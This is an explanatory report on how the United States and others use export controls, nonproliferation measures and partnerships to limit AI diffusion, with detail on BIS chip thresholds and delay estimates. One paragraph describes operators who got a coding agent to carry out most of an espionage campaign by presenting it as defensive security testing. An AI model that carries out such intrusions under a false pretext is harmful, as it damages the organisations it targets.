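# Export controls, nonproliferation measures and partnerships as ways to limit the spread of advanced AI

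## What spreads, by which routes, and which tools are meant

Governments use export controls, nonproliferation measures and partnerships to try to limit who obtains advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and on what terms. The United States matters most here because American companies build many of the most capable AI systems and design most of the chips that run them. China is the other large producer and the main target of American restrictions. All these policies concern diffusion, the spread of AI capability to new holders, who may buy, rent, copy or steal it, or develop it themselves.

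### Models, weights and computing power

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model by running it on enormous numbers of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, the first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

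Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer than training it, though newer "reasoning" models use more because they generate intermediate steps first. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. The weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Computing power, or "compute", comes from physical chips that only a few companies can make, so a government can hope to control its supply.

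A few countries and companies hold most of that supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI supply, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the two countries' combined share at about 90%. They count what the two countries control, while Epoch counts where the chips end up, so American-owned data centres abroad may explain part of the gap. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) place less than 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

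Money, the supply of parts and the speed of construction all help keep AI computing power where it already is. AI chips need advanced logic circuits, memory and packaging, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain. Speed matters because delay is expensive, so companies build where they can switch the chips on soonest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany, and that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million of a lifetime value near $10 billion.

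### The routes by which capability spreads

The simplest route is to buy chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sold its H20 chip in China until the US government tightened its controls and official exports paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that the Chinese company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, and that Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. Buyers barred by law can also get chips through diversion, in which a dealer moves a lawfully sold chip to a user or country that is not allowed to have it.

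A customer can instead rent time on someone else's chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers as the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips. Companies built data centres in those countries and rented computing power to Chinese firms.

Anyone with an account can use a model over the internet without having its weights or the chips to run it. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent (a model that can act through software tools) to try to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators disguised the job as defensive security testing and delegated an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical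 work to the agent. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Renting chips and using a hosted model are both forms of remote access, in which the customer uses something over a network without holding it and the provider can cut the customer off.

A provider cannot cut off access for someone who has stolen a model's weights. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, illustrates the risk of theft with the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. The case is good evidence that states plant insiders in technology companies, but the agents did not take model weights, so it is poor evidence of how easily someone could steal a file as large as a leading model without being noticed.

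In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This copies some of the teacher's ability without needing access to its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to refine others, including DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000. DeepSeek owned both teacher and student, but the method also works on a competitor's closed model, because customers who can query it can collect its outputs. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher.

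Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced such an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so a downloader still needs many AI chips to run it, but can do so without Moonshot's involvement. A developer cannot recall weights after release. Both leading governments nonetheless encourage open release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites the American AI Action Plan, which supports open-weight models, and China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for open-source communities across borders.

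Advanced AI also spreads through people and ideas. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the code, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to AI expertise, which moves with the experts, and cite a Stanford University finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. A country that gathers enough expertise can develop models or chips independently, though slowly if it lacks the factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

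People who lose one route will usually try another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a prediction from earlier research on controlling computing power that buyers will turn first to smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud services, and later to larger quantities of weaker chips. Closing one route completely may therefore reduce diffusion by much less than the traffic that route carried.

### Who the recipients are

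Policymakers worry about rival states, about other states, and about criminals and terrorists, and the three groups need different things.

A rival state (for Washington, chiefly China) has engineers, money, intelligence services and some chip production of its own, so it can use every route. But it needs very large numbers of chips to train leading models, so restricting chips is a plausible way to slow it.

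Most other states neither compete at the frontier nor threaten those who do. Woodward and Rogoyski call them "dependent states" because they rely on models from the United States or China. Winter-Levy writes of "swing states", such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which deal with both powers. The main American fear about swing states is that a host government might steal weights from a data centre on its soil, seize the site in a crisis, or let the technology pass to China. But refusing them the technology can also push them closer to China. Faced with restrictions on advanced American chips, Saudi Arabia expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and put $400 million into the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

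Criminals and terrorists do not need to train a leading model, since an account or a download is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also says that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

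A ban on chip sales to China may thus hamper a Chinese developer who wants 100,000 chips without affecting an extortion gang that works from a laptop. Checks on who opens an account might stop the gang, but they do little against a state that trains its own models. An offer of chips in return for good conduct can influence the UAE but not a terrorist. The groups also overlap in practice. The state-backed spies whom Anthropic caught got in by the route that a petty criminal would use.

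### Four tools and three questions

The names of the tools are easy to confuse, partly because governments often use them together. The tools differ in whether they are compulsory, whom they bind, and what the recipient gets in return.

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before a listed item, or an item for a listed use or user, goes to a foreign country or person. It binds the seller first, and the would-be recipient gets nothing in return for going without the item.

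In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. An archived Commerce Department page, *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, describes it as a licensing, regulatory and enforcement agency with its own special agents. BIS describes dual-use items as having predominantly commercial uses but possibly military ones too, which fits AI chips well. The agency's rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their main statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS's *Is your export activity subject to the EAR?* mentions several other statutes and executive orders behind them.

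An exporter has to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a rule requires a licence for that combination, the exporter applies to BIS and waits for a decision. The EAR also cover re-exports, in which goods move from one foreign country to another, and "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology. Most requirements apply to everyone, but officials can impose one on a single company by letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

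On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also extends export controls to more parties. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that already has American chips must now obtain permission if it later begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

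A nonproliferation measure is a commitment, usually shared by several states and verified in some way, to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. States choose whether to join, and those that do are bound by it. Sometimes the suppliers make the promise. During the Cold War, the Western members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) agreed to restrict technology transfers to the Soviet bloc, which received nothing in return. In other cases, the promise comes from states that might otherwise acquire the capability. Non-nuclear states make such a promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear technology and the same promise from their neighbours. Governments often use export controls to keep these commitments at home, and BIS lists fighting proliferation among the purposes of dual-use controls. The commitment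 is still separate from the law, because a government can repeal its own law without anyone else's agreement.

In a government-industry partnership, AI or chip companies work with a government to test, secure, delay or restrict their products, by agreement rather than under a licence. The agreement binds only the companies that join it, and they may gain government expertise or an easier path to market. Their foreign customers have no say in the agreement, even though it affects their access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. How voluntary this is remains debatable, since a company may agree only because it expects to be ordered to otherwise.

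A supply partnership is a voluntary arrangement in which one government lets another country have advanced chips or models in return for security and end-use conditions. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends a similar approach, in which American finance for computing infrastructure abroad, along with training and trade agreements, is tied to strong security standards. Microsoft's deal with G42, the UAE's leading technology company, is an early case. The companies made the deal, but the Biden administration approved it. Winter-Levy, citing industry sources, reports that one motive was to establish American technology in emerging markets before Chinese companies did.

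### A licence with inspections

Suppose BIS licenses a sale of chips to a Malaysian data centre on condition that the buyer lets inspectors count them every year. The licence works as an export control because the seller may not ship without it. The arrangement also resembles a supply partnership, since the buyer accepts a duty in return for the chips.

The arrangement is an export control with a condition attached, because BIS can respond under its own regulations if the buyer turns the inspectors away, for instance by refusing further licences. No agreement between governments would have failed. If the Malaysian government itself undertook to enforce the inspections, and Washington promised a supply of chips in exchange, the two governments would have a supply partnership, and the licence would be the means of carrying it out. If several supplier states committed to demand the same inspections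 of every buyer, that commitment would be a nonproliferation measure.

The rule of November 2026 contains a similar but simpler case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts sales to qualifying users with American headquarters if the seller reports them. This is only an export control, because the duty to report falls on the seller and no foreign government has promised anything.

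The table shows how each tool could act on each route. Some entries describe rules in force, while others, including most under nonproliferation, describe what governments or companies would have to agree to.

| Route | Export control | Nonproliferation measure | Government-industry partnership | Supply partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Licences by item, destination, user and use | Supplier states refuse the same buyers | Chip companies vet customers | Chips in return for security and end-use conditions |
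| Renting computing power | Licences for data centres that serve restricted companies | States apply common rules to cloud providers | Cloud companies screen customers | Host country polices who uses its data centres |
| Using a model over the internet | Licences for foreign users' access | States agree which capabilities need restricted access | Testing before release; approval of customers | Access on agreed terms |
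| Stealing weights | Indirect: limits on where weights may lawfully go | States agree on minimum security | Government helps developers to secure weights | Security standards at foreign sites |
| Distillation | Indirect: limits on access to the teacher model | States agree to act against unauthorised copying | Developers watch for bulk collection of outputs | Terms of access forbid it |
| Open release | Possible only before publication | States agree to hold back models above a set capability | Developer delays or withholds the weights | Little: the recipient can download without a bargain |
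| People and ideas | Deemed-export rules on controlled technology | States agree to limit sensitive assistance | Developers restrict access to sensitive research | Conditions on shared know-how, though training programmes also spread it |

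## Delay, lead and lasting denial as three different aims

A government that limits the spread of AI may have any of three aims. It may want to delay others in getting a capability. It may want to keep a rival behind the best systems of the day, however good those become. Or it may want to deny a capability to some people permanently. Suppose chip controls cause a Chinese developer to reach some capability 15 months late. The controls have delayed the developer but failed to deny it the capability. They have also preserved a lead if the developer is still 15 months behind when the next capability arrives.

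American officials have often not settled on one of these aims. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the chip controls. She said this was partly because hurting China was one of the few aims people in Washington could agree on, so nobody needed to explain how they would tell whether the policy was working.

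Judging a delay requires estimating when the recipient would have had the capability without the control, and finding out how anyone used the extra time. Judging a lead requires measuring the gap repeatedly. Lasting denial is the hardest aim to meet, because it has no end date and a single terrorist group with the capability may be enough to defeat it.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

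In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target, such as keeping China behind the United States, is defined by the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target is defined by one level of ability and stays the same when better models appear. Her examples are the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

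Toner was answering a proposal to keep misusable AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the danger is real and that society is not ready for it. She objects that although training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, reproducing any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and ever more people, so the regime would become more invasive and less effective. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

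If a capability costs $500 million to train when it first appears, and that cost falls to a third each year, training it will cost about $2 million after five years and $8,500 after ten. If the cost falls to a sixth each year, it will be about $64,000 after five years. The argument against indefinite denial depends on such rates lasting long enough, and nobody knows whether they will last a decade. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, follows the same logic in saying that governance through computing power would probably be infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

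Toner does not extend this argument to frontier targets. She writes that chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Why access widens while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why falling costs need not erode a lead as well. The paper defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training. Efficiency rises when chips do more calculations per dollar, and when better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

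Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of a given performance, so more people can afford it. The performance effect lets a given budget buy a better model, so the largest investors are the first to reach a new capability, X. As efficiency improves, companies with moderate budgets can train a model with X, and eventually individuals can too. By then the largest investors have more advanced capabilities. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a case in which the leader already has a more dangerous capability, Y, when a smaller company first gets X.

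In the simple version of the model, budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. The biggest investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances secret, and both widen the gap. Open release, meanwhile, gives developers models they did not train.

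A lead also loses its value where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further investment gains a leader almost nothing while others catch up. But in algorithmic trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal. Rivalry between states probably includes both kinds of task, so the same measured lead could matter in one and be worthless in the other.

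### How long a rise in cost delays a rival

A short formula follows from this picture. Let a capability cost *C* to train today, and let efficiency improve *r*-fold a year, so that the cost after *t* years is *C*/*r*^*t*. A rival has a budget *B* that grows *g*-fold a year. It can afford the capability once its budget equals the cost:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r* × *g*)

Now a control multiplies the rival's cost by *k*. The rival has to wait until

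*t* = ln(*k* × *C*/*B*) / ln(*r* × *g*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the delay:

delay = ln *k* / ln(*r* × *g*) years

The delay does not depend on the starting cost or the starting budget. With *k* = 4 and a constant budget (*g* = 1), it is about 1.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 0.8 years if it improves sixfold. These numbers are illustrative, and the value of *k* is assumed rather than measured from any real control.

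Stricter controls bring diminishing returns, because doubling the delay requires squaring *k*, from 4 to 16. If efficiency triples each year, a five-year delay requires a control that makes the rival pay 243 times as much. If it improves sixfold each year, the rival must pay 7,776 times as much. No finite *k* gives permanent denial while efficiency keeps improving. To achieve that, a government would have to stop the efficiency gains or keep raising the rival's costs as fast as the gains lower them.

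At the frontier, the same control instead creates a continuing lag. Suppose two developers have equal budgets, one of them is under a control with *k* = 4, and *r* is 3. The free developer reaches X in January 2027 and Y in January 2028. The other reaches X in April 2028 and Y in April 2029. The control continues to have an effect after the second developer reaches X, because that developer still pays four times as much for everything it trains. It therefore reaches each new capability 15 months late for as long as *k* stays at 4. If the free developer also increases its budget faster, the gap grows.

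Faster progress shortens the lag in months without making it less important. At *r* = 6, the second developer is 9 months behind instead of 15. In both cases, its training runs have a quarter as much effective computing power as its competitor's.

### What the estimates of efficiency imply

The delay depends heavily on *r*, and researchers disagree widely about its value. The most familiar estimate, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

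Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher number from newer models. They used results on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation the training method stays the same, so differences in capability show what extra computation buys. In their equation,

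capability = *a* × ln(training computation) + *b*

the term *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *a* averaged 0.168, which means that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because the value of *a* is so uncertain. The third LLaMA generation alone implies a twentyfold gain a year, and the first two imply four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues do not know why.

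In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho revises his best guess to tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, some of it produced by other models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, gives an even higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute yet used to train a model to each level of capability and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. The post's forecast for the following year is about twentyfold, with an interval from 2 to 200. This measure suits the question well because a follower needs only the most efficient known way to reach an old level, but each trend line is based on few models.

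At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. The table applies the formula to these figures, with *k* = 4 throughout. The last column assumes the rival's budget grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which investment in AI hardware has grown over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

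| Yearly efficiency gain (*r*) | Basis for the figure | Delay, constant budget | Delay, budget growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 2.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study, rounded | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 20 | MIRI, expectation for the next year | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
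| 50 | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure somewhat different things. A policymaker still cannot tell from them whether a fourfold rise in cost would mean a delay of a few months or nearly three years.

Better algorithms probably do not help everyone equally, either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. For small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. They found that much of the difference comes from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one example Ho takes from their results, replacing an older type of network with the modern one made training 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as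 efficient at a scale 30 times larger. Training costs may therefore fall more slowly for a group with a small cluster than the headline figures suggest. Ho also warns that the experiments were tiny and that the conclusions for frontier models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that leading companies also differ, with some having efficiency advantages that the rest of the field does not share.

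Other assumptions could lengthen or shorten the delay. *k* would fall if the rival bought smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. It would rise if the rival had to keep using old chips while everyone else's improved about 1.5-fold a year, the rate estimated in *From AGI to ASI*. If the rival does get the better chips, *r* has to include that gain, which cuts the delay from 1.3 years to 0.9 at threefold algorithmic progress. The rival might also respond to the control by spending more or working harder on efficiency. The formula covers only a rival that trains its own model, since one that steals the weights doesn't have to wait.

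The cost of running a trained model is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the model size needed for a given score on one set of tests fell about tenfold in a year.

### What defenders have to do with the time

As an alternative to indefinite denial, Toner proposes building defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests that governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and encourage companies to put the best models into defensive software. For biological attacks, she lists screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective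 equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many pathogens, and much of this work requires no AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classes export controls and model safeguards as capability-modifying, because they change which capabilities exist or who has them. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm. A society can avoid harmful use by making it harder or riskier, defend against the use when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. If the threat is a terrorist group using AI to attack a power grid, international agreements that make prosecution likely are a form of avoidance, software that finds and patches weaknesses is a defence, and backup power for hospitals is a remedy.

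To do any of this, a society has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues call the ability to keep repeating this cycle resilience, and they acknowledge that the cycle often breaks down. Agencies may lack money or skill, those who understand the risk may fail to persuade others, and countries may not coordinate. A delay of 15 months looks short compared with the decades societies took to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

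A delay therefore has little value unless someone has planned how to use it. Suppose that utilities need three years to secure a power grid, and that an attack capability would spread in one year without controls and in 2.3 years with them. The controls would more than double the time available, but the utilities would still not finish before the capability spread. Although the work completed by then would help, a government that counted only the months gained would overestimate the benefit of the controls.

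Restrictions can also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes three quantities: how far freely downloadable models trail closed ones, how long attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route, and how much protection defenders have installed. A restriction that barely slows a capable attacker but keeps a hospital's security contractor from using the model can make things worse. Some governments and companies try to avoid this by giving defenders early access.

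*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses a similar idea in its test for releasing model weights. Whether a capability is tolerable may depend on how strong a society's defences are.

Toner sees two ways to give defenders a longer buffer: postponing wide availability through limited, targeted restrictions, and noticing dangerous capabilities sooner so that work on defences can start earlier. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon are one example of the second. She thinks many who call for nonproliferation really want something close to this, with a year or two of delay before open release and time for defenders to prepare. If so, part of the dispute comes from using "nonproliferation" to mean both a short delay and permanent denial.

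### When time or a lead may not be enough

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work. If progress is very fast, governments might face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, and she doubts they would cope. Even a single threat could develop too quickly for defences to keep up. For example, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the buffer would end before anyone knew it had begun. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot stop. Although societies have long experience with criminals using new tools, they have none with machines more capable than themselves.

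Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because whoever has the best model can defend against anything weaker. For example, a more capable model could find and fix software flaws before a less capable one exploits them. If this worked everywhere, keeping a lead would be enough, and the spread of older capabilities would matter much less. Toner thinks this defense can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one use of the buffer.

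Pilz and colleagues set out when a lead in AI helps defenders against attackers with weaker models. Some technologies favour the attacker however skilled the defender is. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The defender's lead also has to be large. It is largest against individuals and smallest against well-funded states, and it shrinks as performance nears a ceiling, although a leader with more chips can still run more copies of its model. Defensive systems may need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which governments would have to permit and citizens might reject. If the best models are hard to control, using them for defence also adds a new danger.

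Where the attacker has such an advantage, Heim and Pilz want governments to act early and prepare ways to delay proliferation substantially, including tighter control over who can use large amounts of computing power.

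## How export controls on AI chips work

Chip controls raise a rival's costs by a factor of *k*, because a developer that cannot openly buy the best chips has to use more expensive substitutes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these controls through licences.

### From an order to a decision

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders a thousand H100 chips from an American distributor. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and many developers trained their leading models on it over the next two years.

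The distributor first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Other products that contain these chips have entries ending in ".z", so a seller cannot avoid the control by putting the chip in a different machine.

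Whether a seller needs a licence also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), sellers of advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries before November 2026, when BIS added five more. They also need one for any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. The seller would therefore still need a licence if the Shanghai company had the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Munich.

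The distributor then checks the buyer and the purpose. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply, even with many goods that otherwise don't require one. Other rules cover sales for particular purposes, such as making advanced chips in China, and depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. If an order shows signs of an improper user or destination, which BIS calls red flags, the seller must investigate before shipping.

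A licence exception may let the seller ship without applying for a licence. BIS has exceptions for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming chips, though it requires advance notice of some of these sales. The H100 does not qualify because it is a data-centre chip.

The distributor therefore has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no presumption either way.

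Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licenses to export H100 chips to China. That month, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must fall below limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory. The bandwidth limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both limits. Applicants must also supply certifications and supporting data, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

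Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and that BIS still presumes denial for re-exports. BIS would therefore presume denial if the distributor shipped the same thousand chips to the same buyer from a warehouse in Singapore.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

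TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

AI models mostly multiply numbers and add up the results. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of these multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score roughly the same whichever length a designer quotes speeds for.

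Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the TPP is the same. When the TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which is close to the 759 obtained by dividing 12 million by 15,800.

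The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. BIS measures its area in square millimetres and counts only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

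The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), as corrected that February, sets these thresholds:

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
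| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Paragraph *b* covers weaker chips than paragraph *a*, and sellers of data-centre chips under paragraph *b* can use exceptions that H100 sellers cannot.

Without a density limit, a company could sell small chips that each fell below the TPP threshold, and the buyer could link thousands of them. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so paragraph a.2 applies. At 500 square millimetres, its density is 4.0 and paragraph b.2 applies. At 700 square millimetres, its density is 2.9 and the chip is not listed, but the maker has used more than twice as much expensive silicon as in the 300-square-millimetre version for the same speed.

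### Chips designed to fall under the threshold

The first version of the listing, in October 2022, covered only chips that both reached 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It had no density test. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so BIS had reason to treat a fast connection as a sign that a chip was meant for AI training.

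Nvidia's leading chip in China at the time, the A100, reached both limits. Its score was 4,992 and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It later changed the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. The A800 and H800 were legal because the control applied only to chips that reached both limits.

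A slower connection between chips lengthens training somewhat, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* replaced the original criteria with simpler ones based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The A800 and the H800 have the same TPP as the chips they were derived from, so the new criteria covered both. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries through which buyers might divert chips.

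Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 in paragraph b.1. Its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 in b.2. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

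Because a published threshold shows designers what they may still sell, they will always be tempted to build to it. A better measure did not end this avoidance, but it meant that buyers got a chip much slower than the unrestricted version. The A800 kept all of the A100's computing speed, while the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold, and estimate that more recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

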